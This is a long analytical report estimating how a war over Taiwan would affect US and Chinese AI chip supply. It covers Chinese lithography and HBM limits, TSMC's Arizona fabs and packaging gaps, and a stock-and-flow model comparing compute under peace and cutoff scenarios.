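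China should be able to make more AI chips later in the decade. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, eight times the 2026 figure. For 2030, it gives a deliberately optimistic estimate of 12 to 18 million. That would require Chinese memory makers to process 2 million wafers a month, when some analysts expect 1.4 million, and to use 30 percent of them for HBM. The estimate also relies on guesses about a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. If war came in 2030, China could still have many times its 2026 domestic output.

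### Older and newer lithography

Chinese AI chips are weaker partly because SMIC can't buy the best machines for printing them. SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. TSMC's leading processes use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, which can print much finer patterns in one exposure.

Multipatterning lets a fab make fine patterns with DUV by splitting one layer into several exposures, each filling in lines between those of the last. It takes more machine time, and every extra exposure can misalign the pattern or introduce a defect. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent.

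Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers worked on it under false names, using parts salvaged from older ASML machines and restricted components from Japan. The prototype produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The hardest part to copy was the optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss.

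The news since then doesn't suggest a faster schedule. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Around the same time, a startup called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source of just over 15 watts. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company didn't switch it on at the exhibition and seems to measure its power at the source, before the optics absorb some of the light. Langdao says the light source is three to five years from commercial production, and a complete machine would also need the optics and the mechanism that moves the wafer.

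Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. They may be too pessimistic, since the Shenzhen team had ASML veterans and an existing machine to copy. But ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. Even if the Shenzhen prototype makes a chip in 2028, such machines probably couldn't supply a large fab until years later. Chinese EUV machines are therefore very unlikely to affect how many AI chips China could make in a war this decade.

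China is closer to making its own DUV machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that production had begun by July 2026, with limited commercial use to follow. SMIC and Huawei are testing an advanced model from a Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that the machine uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, China might struggle to build more of these machines during a war.

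### What would change in a war

These estimates all assume peace. China still buys much of its chipmaking equipment and materials from the United States, Japan and Europe, and a war over Taiwan would put those purchases at risk. Losing them could greatly reduce China's chip production, and American strikes on mainland fabs could reduce it further.

China would probably lose access to foreign memory first. Huawei might still get some smuggled HBM, but South Korean suppliers would be under much more pressure to stop the smuggling. Huawei's HBM stockpile could have cushioned the loss in 2025, but the company will probably have used up both the stockpile and its TSMC dies before a war in 2027, by the end of 2026. Beijing could seize the plants Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, which are some of their biggest for memory, but those also depend on foreign tools.

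China would also have to keep its chipmaking machines running. The investment firm Bernstein, cited in Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, estimates that Chinese suppliers account for 28 percent of new sales of wafer-making equipment in China in 2026 and forecasts 52 percent in 2028. Presumably an even larger share of the equipment already in the fabs is foreign, and it will need spare parts and servicing for years. The argument that a captured TSMC fab couldn't run without allied support applies to SMIC too, although SMIC has had since 2022 to adapt to restrictions. The EUV project also employs about 100 recent graduates to take apart and reassemble components from foreign lithography machines, including DUV ones, and their experience would be very useful if ASML's engineers stopped coming.

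Expanding HBM production would be harder even if the existing lines kept running. Making HBM requires tools that thin wafers, cut deep channels through them and bond layers together, and several of the most important come from Japan, the Netherlands and Austria. China can legally import many of them in peacetime. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. Chinese companies may be buying early in case the rules tighten, though ordinary demand could also explain the increase.

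Huawei's plans could make it more dependent on these tools. iXBT's *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a new Huawei memory design that bonds whole wafers directly to one another. EV Group of Austria is the main supplier of machines for that step. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026, but a first model may not be ready to replace imports in mass production.

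A shortage of chemicals could stop production sooner than a shortage of machines. SemiAnalysis says SMIC and CXMT still receive large volumes of chemicals and materials that only one foreign company makes. A fab can run for some time with an ageing machine, but it can't process a wafer without the right chemicals. The fabs surely store some, but the number of months their supplies would last is probably the most important unknown in any estimate of China's wartime output. Some of these chemicals also spoil with age, which limits how much a fab can usefully store.

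China would have more flexibility with logic chips than with memory. If the Ascend 950 needs only a tenth to a third of SMIC's advanced wafers, the government could order SMIC to prioritize AI chips over phone processors and keep Ascend production going even if SMIC's total output fell sharply. It could also have CXMT, whose three fabs each process about 100,000 wafers a month, make more of the slower memory used in the 950PR. China might then produce more H100-equivalents than its HBM supply alone would suggest, though in chips that are worse at training models and generating answers.

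If a war began around the end of 2026 and the fabs kept running at their 2026 pace, a reasonable central guess is that Huawei would produce 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first year. Extra 950PRs could raise that figure, as could CXMT's expansion if the tools for it had already arrived. If shortages halved memory output, the figure would drop to about 250,000. If a chemical with no available substitute ran out, it could fall close to zero until a Chinese supplier learned to make a replacement.

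## How soon could the US and its allies replace Taiwan's output?

After a cutoff, the United States and its allies would still have TSMC's working fab in Arizona and the advanced fabs run by Intel and Samsung. These plants could probably process enough wafers for a lot of AI chips. Packaging is the bigger problem, because most of it is still done in Taiwan and the first large American replacement is not due until 2028.

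### Advanced fabs outside Taiwan

Foundries name their processes in nanometres. The names no longer match any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process that packs transistors more densely. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, use a 4-nanometre process.

TSMC's first Arizona fab has run the 4-nanometre process since the end of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). It already makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to BOL News' *Trump to headline TSMC's next expansion Phoenix operations event in Arizona*, which cites Bloomberg. The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026) lists Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as other customers.

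TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing the machines. It expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. The third fab will get its machines in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Nikkei's sources, cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025), say a fab can need up to a year after its machines arrive to reach production, so the third fab should start production in 2028.

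| Plant | Process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre | Producing, including Nvidia's Blackwell |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre | Volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre | Production likely in 2028 |
| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3-nanometre | Volume production due in 2028 |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A, Intel's rival to 2-nanometre | Producing, mostly Intel's own processors |
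| Samsung, South Korea | Down to 2-nanometre | Producing, mostly phone processors |
| Samsung, Texas | 2-nanometre | Two factories planned, with Tesla as the first major customer |

TSMC plans to build many more than three fabs in Arizona. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion, and construction of a fifth phase was due to begin on 4 December. TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026) puts the eventual total at ten fabs and two packaging plants. TSMC is also looking at sites in Texas. Most of these projects have no opening date.

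TSMC describes its Arizona output only as "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. In 2020, it originally planned 20,000 from the first fab. Allcom's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*, from around 2022, gives a planned 50,000 for the first two fabs together. The whole site should eventually process at least 100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, but TSMC hasn't said when.

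Taiwan's capacity is much larger than America's and is growing quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC expects to be able to process about 90,000 2-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026 and to increase that capacity by 70 percent a year through 2028. At that rate, it would reach about 260,000 a month by the end of 2028. Intel's Fab 52 can probably process about 40,000 a month when full. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that it would build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. America could therefore make many more chips than it does now and still depend on Taiwan for most of its supply.

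### America's share of world output

SEMI, an industry association, expects current projects to raise total American chip capacity by 50 percent by 2030, Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. The United States would still have only about 10 percent of world production, much as it did in 2020, because Taiwan, China and others are also adding capacity. The forecast came before TSMC's July announcement, but fabs announced in 2026 will add little before 2030.

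Trump wants 50 percent by 2029, about five times the forecast share and a year sooner. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wants to move about 40 percent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that Lutnick also wants companies to buy half of their chips from American fabs or face 100 percent tariffs. Neither Trump's target nor Lutnick's looks achievable by 2029. TSMC began building its third Arizona fab in 2025 and will need about three years to get it running, so any fab meant to produce much by 2029 should already be under construction.

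American fabs have also struggled to find buyers. Executives told Mickle that chips made in the United States cost over 25 percent more, and a company that paid this premium would be at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't. Losing Taiwan's output would hurt all of them, so each had little reason to be the first to switch to American chips. Cost would hardly matter after a cutoff, but new fabs couldn't be built quickly.

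The 10 percent figure is a poor guide to AI chips, because it covers chips of every kind and AI chips need few wafers. A Blackwell has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and roughly 60 of these dies fit on a wafer. If two-thirds of them work, one wafer supplies 20 Blackwells. At 20,000 wafers a month, the first Arizona fab could make the dies for 4.8 million Blackwells a year. Each equals about 2.3 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so that is about 11 million H100-equivalents a year. US-aligned developers are adding about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and this fab could supply the dies for roughly 40 percent of that total. The first two fabs, making 50,000 wafers a month between them, could supply the dies for all of it.

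This calculation is rough because the yield is a guess, the fab's real output might be lower than planned, and other customers currently use some of the wafers. In an emergency, though, the US government could prioritize AI chips over phone chips. Even half of 11 million would be far more than China is likely to make for itself.

### Why an Arizona fab still needs Taiwan

TSMC can't yet turn Arizona's dies into AI chips without sending them to Taiwan. Jacobs points out that Nvidia's first wafer from the Arizona fab still had to cross the Pacific for packaging. TSMC has packaging plants in six parts of Taiwan, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, and none yet running in the United States. If a war closed the route to Taiwan, the Arizona fab could keep making Blackwell dies, but they would go unused for lack of packaging.

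Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* gives these dates for replacing the Taiwanese steps:

- Amkor, an American packaging company working with TSMC, should start production in Peoria, Arizona, in early 2028.
- GlobalFoundries should begin making interposers, the thin layers of silicon wiring under the dies and memory, in New York in the first half of 2028.
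- TSMC should have its own advanced packaging in Arizona before 2029.

The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* puts TSMC's own packaging slightly later, in 2029.

Tom's Hardware concludes that America will have a complete supply chain for advanced AI chips by 2029 or 2030, once Micron and SK Hynix have also opened plants there to assemble high-bandwidth memory. That seems a little optimistic. The GlobalFoundries agreement covers CoWoS-S, TSMC's packaging with one large interposer, while Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges. The companies also haven't disclosed whether plants in Arizona will use GlobalFoundries' interposers or how many it will make, and even a complete supply chain could have very little capacity.

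Companies could package chips elsewhere before 2028. Intel already offers advanced packaging in the United States, and Samsung and Amkor have packaging lines in South Korea. But engineers design each interposer for one processor, matching its dies, memory and power supply, so a Blackwell designed for TSMC's packaging would need a new package before Intel could assemble it. This would be much easier than redesigning the processor, because the dies could stay nearly the same, but designing, testing and manufacturing the new package in volume would probably still take most of a year. Companies could do much of this work before a war, and it may be the least expensive precaution available to them.

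The memory would be easier to get. It could go straight from South Korean factories to packaging plants in Korea or America, as long as the war didn't spread to Korea or its shipping routes.

TSMC's Arizona fab also depends on Taiwan for the masks that carry a chip's pattern, because TSMC makes most of its advanced masks there. The fab could keep printing Blackwell chips with the masks it already has, but it would need another supplier for new designs or when those masks wore out. Intel makes its own advanced masks in the United States, but its mask shops are set up for Intel's manufacturing processes.

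It is hard to judge how much foundries outside Taiwan depend on Taiwanese materials. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, has claimed that even Samsung's and Intel's fabs couldn't make chips without inputs from Taiwan, and that replacing those inputs would take years. He did not list the inputs. If he is right, having several foundries outside Taiwan provides less security than it appears to, because a shortage of one material could stop all of them.

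The loss of TSMC's engineers would probably do the most lasting damage. TSMC sends experienced people from Taiwan to start new fabs and solve difficult problems. An advanced process now involves more than 1,000 steps, and EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* describes extensive work to transfer and validate a process at a new site. The first Arizona fab could probably keep running with its current staff. The second would be much more vulnerable if war came before mid-2027, because its opening date depends on help from Taiwan. For America's own chip supply, evacuating the engineers, as McKinney and Harris proposed, might matter more than demolishing the fabs.

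TSMC also develops its new processes in Taiwan. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity and reach high volume. If TSMC lost its laboratories, the Arizona fabs could keep using the processes already installed there, but they would have no newer process to move to for years, and Intel and Samsung would take the lead in the industry.

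### Moving a design to Samsung or Intel

An AI company that lost TSMC could ask Intel or Samsung to make its chips, but neither could use the files prepared for TSMC. The company could keep most of the logical design, which specifies what the chip computes, but it would have to redo much of the physical layout because its building blocks are designed for a particular manufacturing process. These blocks include small logic circuits, memory cells and the circuits that exchange data with high-bandwidth memory.

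Samsung's and Intel's transistors differ from TSMC's in size, speed and electrical behaviour, and each foundry has its own rules about how close together wires can run. To move a chip design from TSMC to either foundry, engineers would need to replace its building blocks, rearrange tens of billions of transistors, reroute the wires and check that every signal still arrives on time. Intel's 18A process also changes where the wires can go, because it brings power in through the back of the wafer, while TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometre processes bring it in through the front.

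Even a move between TSMC's own processes can require a new layout. TSMC says the design rules for its future A13 process will be compatible with those for its predecessor, A14, so that customers can reuse their circuits. It presents this as an advantage of A13, which suggests that not every new process is compatible with the one before it.

Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, which is a reasonable starting point for the delay. The company would skip some of the early work but might have to wait for new building blocks, so a new layout might take 9 to 15 months. The foundry would then need four or five months to make the first wafers and package the chips. Testing would take a few more months, or longer if a mistake required new masks. Volume production would add about four months. A reasonable estimate for the total is about two years,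 with a range from 18 months to three years.

Phone chips have moved between manufacturers faster. In late 2021, Qualcomm announced a processor made by Samsung, and about six months later it announced a version made by TSMC. But its engineers must have started on the second version long before the first went on sale. AI companies could switch as quickly only if they started before the war. Nvidia has invested $5 billion in Intel and agreed to collaborate with it on AI chips, which may give Nvidia a head start.

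The new foundry would also have to reach a good yield. With the same defect rate as in the Huawei example, only about 12 percent of Blackwell-sized dies would work, and a wafer would supply three or four Blackwells instead of 20. Intel and Samsung don't publish yields for dies this large. Their yields may be much better than 12 percent, but they have far less experience than TSMC with the biggest AI dies. A company could lose less of each wafer to defects by splitting its design into smaller dies, but that would take still more engineering.

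Making more Blackwells in Arizona would therefore be much quicker than moving any chip to another foundry. Rubin would need the second Arizona fab, because the first doesn't run a 3-nanometre process.

### From 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things.

| Time | What it measures | Origin |
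|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | From installing machines in a finished fab to volume production | Nikkei's sources, in TrendForce |
| 20 months | Other firms catching up with TSMC | A report cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |
| 5 to 7 years | From starting to develop a new process to high volume | TSMC's chief executive |
| 10 years or more | How far the industry would fall behind without Taiwan's fabs and engineers | A guest on ChinaTalk, 2022 |
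| 15 years | How long world chip output would stay depressed | ChinaTalk's introduction to the same discussion |

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* takes the 20-month figure from a report but doesn't explain how the report reached it. The figure is plausible as an estimate of the time needed to match TSMC's technology alone, since Intel and Samsung already make chips on processes that compete with TSMC's 2-nanometre one. But a firm that matched TSMC's best process could still make only a small fraction as many wafers, and have no spare packaging capacity and no AI chip designs that fit its process. So 20 months is closer to the time before large-scale replacement could begin than to the time needed to replace Taiwan's output.

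The 15-year figure is about all chips, not just AI chips. ChinaTalk predicted that losing Taiwan's chip industry would reduce world production to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years", because replacing it would take trillions of dollars and decades of engineering knowledge. ChinaTalk gave no calculation. Even if Taiwan makes more than half of the world's chips, as is usually estimated, the factories elsewhere would still produce much more than the whole world did in the early 2000s. The prediction makes sense only if most of those factories also stopped for lack of Taiwanese inputs.

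Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a guest in the discussion, was somewhat less pessimistic. He thought new fabs elsewhere would take at least a few years, and that without Taiwan's engineers the industry would be a decade or more behind. He said this in 2022, before TSMC had made any commercial wafers in Arizona. His point about engineers is still a good one, but the United States would now start with a working TSMC fab and a trained workforce.

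### A plausible timetable

If Taiwan's deliveries stopped at the end of 2026, US-aligned developers would receive few new AI chips in 2027 beyond those already on their way. Existing inventories wouldn't help for long. Mickle describes a confidential 2022 industry report that found many of the largest American tech companies had enough semiconductors to operate for several months. Their reserves of AI chips are probably smaller, because they install these chips as fast as they can get them. Later in 2027, Intel and the Korean packaging lines might begin finishing dies from Arizona.

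In 2028, Amkor's plant could open and the second Arizona fab might reach volume production, perhaps a year behind schedule. Output that year could be several million H100-equivalents. The first redesigned chips from Intel or Samsung would arrive around the end of the year. By 2029 or 2030, the allies could plausibly be adding as much compute each year as they added in 2026. That assumes they gave AI chips priority and got most of TSMC's key engineers out of Taiwan.

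The US and its allies might beat this timetable because the war would free up machinery. TSMC's chief financial officer said on the October earnings call that chipmaking tools were in tight supply. If TSMC could no longer build 13 plants in Taiwan, ASML and other toolmakers could send the machines meant for those plants to Arizona, Japan and Korea. Buildings, power and trained staff would then limit the pace. The loss of a Taiwanese material could just as easily delay the whole timetable by a year or more.

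Even after returning to the 2026 level, the allies would be far behind where they would have been in peacetime. Three more years of growth at the recent rate would increase annual additions about fifteenfold. That growth might well have slowed anyway, but the loss would still be very large.

The delay would be much shorter if the cutoff came in 2030, because Arizona should have packaging plants and a 2-nanometre fab running by then. This might give Beijing a reason to act earlier.

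## Who would lose more compute if the fabs were destroyed?

The United States would lose far more compute than China, because nearly all of its new AI chips come from Taiwan and only about a third of China's do. But if the cutoff came at the end of 2026, US-aligned developers would already have roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, compared with a little over 3 million in China. Strategists disagree about whether losing Taiwan could put China ahead.

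### The rival assessments

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that a Chinese invasion would harm the West's AI "much more than it would damage China's". It says the West depends on Taiwan alone for high-end AI chips, while China spends as much on its own chip industry every year as the United States committed in the CHIPS Act, its 2022 law to subsidise domestic chip production. It also makes the stronger claim that an invasion could reverse the West's advantage and give China a decisive lead in AI.

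China's spending does little to support the stronger claim. It makes it likely that some Chinese production would survive a war, but despite the spending, Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a commentary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that if China ends its dependence on Taiwanese manufacturing much sooner than America does, America will be more vulnerable than China to both war and natural disaster.

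*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is less sure that the United States would come out behind. It suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its lead, because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The author expects Chinese chip production to survive better than Taiwan's, but thinks it isn't very competitive. The author is "pretty uncertain", says the balance depends on how quickly each country's domestic production grows, and calls for proper modeling.

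There was once a good argument that a war would set China back more than the West. In peacetime, China could buy the same Taiwanese chips as everybody else, so it could hope to match the West's computing power. A war would probably destroy the fabs or cut off the foreign chemicals they need. The West could rebuild the fabs because it makes most of the machines and materials, but China couldn't, so it would be giving up its chance to match the West.

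The American export controls of October 2022 undermined this argument's assumption that China could buy chips like everybody else. A war can only deprive a country of chips it would otherwise have received, so if the United States has already stopped China from buying Taiwan's best chips, China would lose little more if the fabs were destroyed. The effect of the controls was gradual because China kept getting Taiwanese-made chips by other routes, but by late 2026 smuggling was the main one left.

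### A stock-and-flow model

Each side's compute after a cutoff depends on its stock and on the flow that survives. Call the stock S and the surviving yearly flow F. After T years, a side has

S + F × T

China catches up when its total equals America's, which happens after

T = (S_US − S_China) / (F_China − F_US) years.

This gives a sensible answer only if China's surviving flow of chips is larger than America's. Otherwise, China never catches up, however many chips America has lost.

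Suppose the United States has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. In peacetime, the United States adds 10 million a year and China adds 1.5 million; after a cutoff, each adds 1 million. The table shows each country's total after two years, in millions, for this case and two variations.

| | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 30 | 5 | 6 to 1 |
| Cutoff, each side adding 1 a year | 12 | 4 | 3 to 1 |
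| Cutoff, China adding 3 a year | 12 | 8 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Peace, with China buying freely and adding 10 a year | 30 | 22 | 1.4 to 1 |

The cutoff halves the American lead. If both sides then add 1 million a year, the gap stays at 8 million but shrinks relative to their totals. If China adds 3 million a year while the US still adds 1 million, China catches up after four years, when each side has 14 million.

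The last row shows why the export controls mattered so much to the old argument. If China could buy chips freely, America's compute lead would be only 1.4 to 1 in peacetime but 3 to 1 after a cutoff, so war would improve America's relative position. With China mostly shut out of the market, war would reduce America's lead.

### The model with real numbers

The table below applies the model to a cutoff at the end of 2026, with stocks and flows in millions of H100-equivalents. The low case uses assumptions that shrink the American lead, and the high case uses assumptions that widen it.

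| | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock | 35 | 44 | 57 |
| Chinese stock | 5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| US surviving flow per year | 0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Chinese surviving flow per year | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ratio at the cutoff | 7 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| Ratio after two years | 3 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| Time until China catches up | about 9 years | never | never |

The range for the American stock comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that current spending would double or triple the world's AI compute in a year. The world total would then be 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the table subtracts China's share from that. The range for the Chinese stock reflects uncertainty about smuggling.

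America's surviving flow is harder to estimate. According to a figure caption in Hendrycks et al., an invasion would remove the West's access to new AI chips, so the low case sets the flow at zero. Zero is probably too pessimistic beyond the first year or so, because the advanced fabs in Arizona and South Korea would remain. But the flow would be small at first. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* counts more than 300 companies in Taiwan's chip industry, which covers everything from design and masks to packaging and testing, and losing so many suppliers at once would slow down any replacement. The central case averages almost nothing in 2027 and about 5 million in 2028. The high case assumes that half of the first Arizona fab's wafers go into AI chips and that somebody can package them from the start.

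For China, the central case uses what Huawei could probably make in a year without foreign memory, and the high case halves that amount to account for wartime shortages. The low case uses a Council on Foreign Relations forecast of 4 million Huawei chips in 2027, which assumes "very aggressive" growth. If those chips were as powerful as Huawei's 2026 chips, they would equal about 2.6 million H100s, and smaller Chinese designers might bring the total to 3.2 million. To reach 4 million chips, Huawei would need memory for four times as many chips as Chinese memory alone could supply in 2026, and would have to get it during a war.

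Even so, China would need about nine years to catch up in the low case. In the central case, if America got no new chips at all, China would need about 80 years, and none of the chips would still work by then. To catch up within three years under the same assumption, China would have to add nearly 14 million H100-equivalents a year, about 27 times the central estimate.

The model slightly overstates the American stock on the day of the cutoff, because companies need time to install the chips they buy. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running. But the uninstalled chips would already be in America or on their way there, so American data centres would keep growing for several months after the fabs stopped. The model also leaves out chips that TSMC had finished or nearly finished. Up to four months of deliveries could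 still arrive, adding as many as 8 million H100-equivalents to the American total.

### Three meanings of "lose more"

The weaker claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors, that the West would suffer more damage, is right in the central case on every measure of the loss, but the size of the difference depends a lot on the measure.

The simplest measure is the number of chips. If both sides kept adding compute at their 2026 pace, America would gain 52 million H100-equivalents over two years of peace and China 2.8 million. After a cutoff, America would gain 5 million and China 1 million. America would therefore lose 47 million, about 26 times China's loss of 1.8 million. The number of chips matters most for the economy, because it determines how much work AI systems can do in each country.

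America would also lose a larger share of its expected growth in compute, about 90 percent compared with 64 percent for China. The Chinese figure is somewhat misleading, because much of the loss comes from foreign memory and stockpiled parts, and the stockpiles would run out even in peacetime. Losing only the smuggled chips made in Taiwan would reduce China's expected growth by about a third.

In a contest between the two, the ratio of American to Chinese compute matters more. After two years it would be about 16 to 1 in peace and 11 to 1 after a cutoff. The ratio would fall by much less than American growth would, because most of the compute on both sides is already installed. America would have 51 percent of the compute it would have had in peace and China would have 70 percent, so the ratio would be 51/70, or about 73 percent, of what it would have been.

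Assuming that peacetime supply would stay at its 2026 pace is cautious. If it kept growing about two and a half times a year, as it has recently, America would expect well over 200 million new H100-equivalents in 2027 and 2028, and it would lose nearly all of them if the fabs were destroyed. China couldn't keep up with that growth. Even on the Council's aggressive forecast, Huawei's output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI thinks it could stay around 1 percent through 2028 with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. A few more years of peace would probably widen the American lead a lot, so in a cutoff America would lose some of its current lead and the additional lead it was about to gain.

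American export policy can reverse the result. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the United States would gain less than 4 times as much. Suppose China added a quarter as much compute as America each year, mostly by buying Taiwanese-made chips. The American lead would be about 6 to 1 after two years of peace but about 11 to 1 after a cutoff, because the cutoff would leave China with only its own small production.

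The more chips America sells to China, the more compute China would lose if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed. This isn't a good reason to sell China more chips, since it would keep every chip it had bought before the war. But as a side effect, American export controls make Taiwan's fabs less valuable to China.

### A recalculation of AI 2027

A post on the LessWrong forum, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, reaches a much worse result for the United States. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and an aligned one does what humanity wants.) The post modifies the compute forecast behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, race each other.

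In May 2025, OpenBrain can perform 6.4 × 10^26 operations a month, about nine times DeepCent's 7.2 × 10^25. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold each year and DeepCent's fivefold. If both kept growing at these rates, their compute would be equal in January 2031.

The post then supposes that a war destroys Taiwan's chip production in either March or November 2026. Both countries have to rely on domestic chips, and America's supply drops from over 90 percent of the former world market to 5 or 7.5 percent of it, a 12- to 18-fold cut. OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' compute, which multiplies its own by 2.5, and DeepCent does the same in China. Chinese spies also steal OpenBrain's best model in January 2027, which in the simulation gives DeepCent all of OpenBrain's progress up to then.

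The results depend on how much compute matters to progress:

- If progress rises with the square root of compute, OpenBrain stays ahead as long as nobody steals its model. With the theft, its lead shrinks to eight months after a November invasion or three months after a March one.
- If progress is proportional to compute, DeepCent draws level in late 2028 after a November invasion and around the middle of 2028 after a March one. If OpenBrain fails to absorb its rivals, DeepCent draws level in early 2028 even with the later invasion.

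A lead of months matters to the post's argument because, in the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, the Americans use theirs to slow down and make their AI safe. If they had no lead to spare, slowing down would let China pass them.

Its estimate of the American loss is reasonable. In the central case above, American supply falls from 26 million to 2.5 million a year, about a tenfold cut. The problem is that the published code cuts American chip production on the day of the invasion but doesn't cut Chinese production at all, so DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold every year and overtakes OpenBrain's in December 2027.

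Fivefold growth would be hard to achieve even in peace. On the estimates used here, all the compute on the Chinese mainland, including smuggled chips, grew only about 1.7 times in 2026. DeepCent could outgrow the rest of China for a while by taking over other companies' chips, but in the post it does that in May 2026, so afterwards it can't grow much faster than the country. If the only change to the code were to hold Chinese production at its level on the day of a November invasion, OpenBrain would still have more monthly compute in late 2028. The post's pessimistic result therefore comes mostly from its assumption about Chinese growth and only partly from the loss of Taiwan.

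### Growing output and ageing chips

The simple model makes the opposite mistake, because it holds Chinese production constant. The table below shows each side's total compute in millions of H100-equivalents, ignoring worn-out chips. Huawei's output comes from Epoch AI's forecasts, with 1 million in 2028 and 15 million in 2030, the middle of the deliberately optimistic range. The 4 million for 2029 is interpolated. The replacement column assumes that the allies add 1 million in 2027, 4 million in 2028, 13 million in 2029 and 26 million in 2030.

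| End of | US, no new chips | US, with replacement fabs and packaging | China, optimistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 44 | 44 | 3.3 |
| 2027 | 44 | 45 | 3.8 |
| 2028 | 44 | 49 | 4.8 |
| 2029 | 44 | 62 | 9 |
| 2030 | 44 | 88 | 24 |

If America got no new chips for five years, China would probably pass it in 2031 or 2032. With replacement, America would still lead by nearly 4 to 1 at the end of 2030, much less than 13 to 1. The Chinese figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because they depend on memory makers expanding enormously during a war while buying tools from countries that would probably be on America's side.

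Chips also wear out, which is worse for whichever side isn't getting new ones. If they last five years, nearly all of the American chips sold before 2026 would be gone by the end of 2030. If America got no replacements, it would have about 26 million H100-equivalents left, while China would still have about 22 million because most of its chips would be new. China would then take the lead early in 2031. Five years may be too short, since owners who couldn't buy new chips would surely repair old ones and run them for longer, but a side without new chips would still lose its lead eventually.

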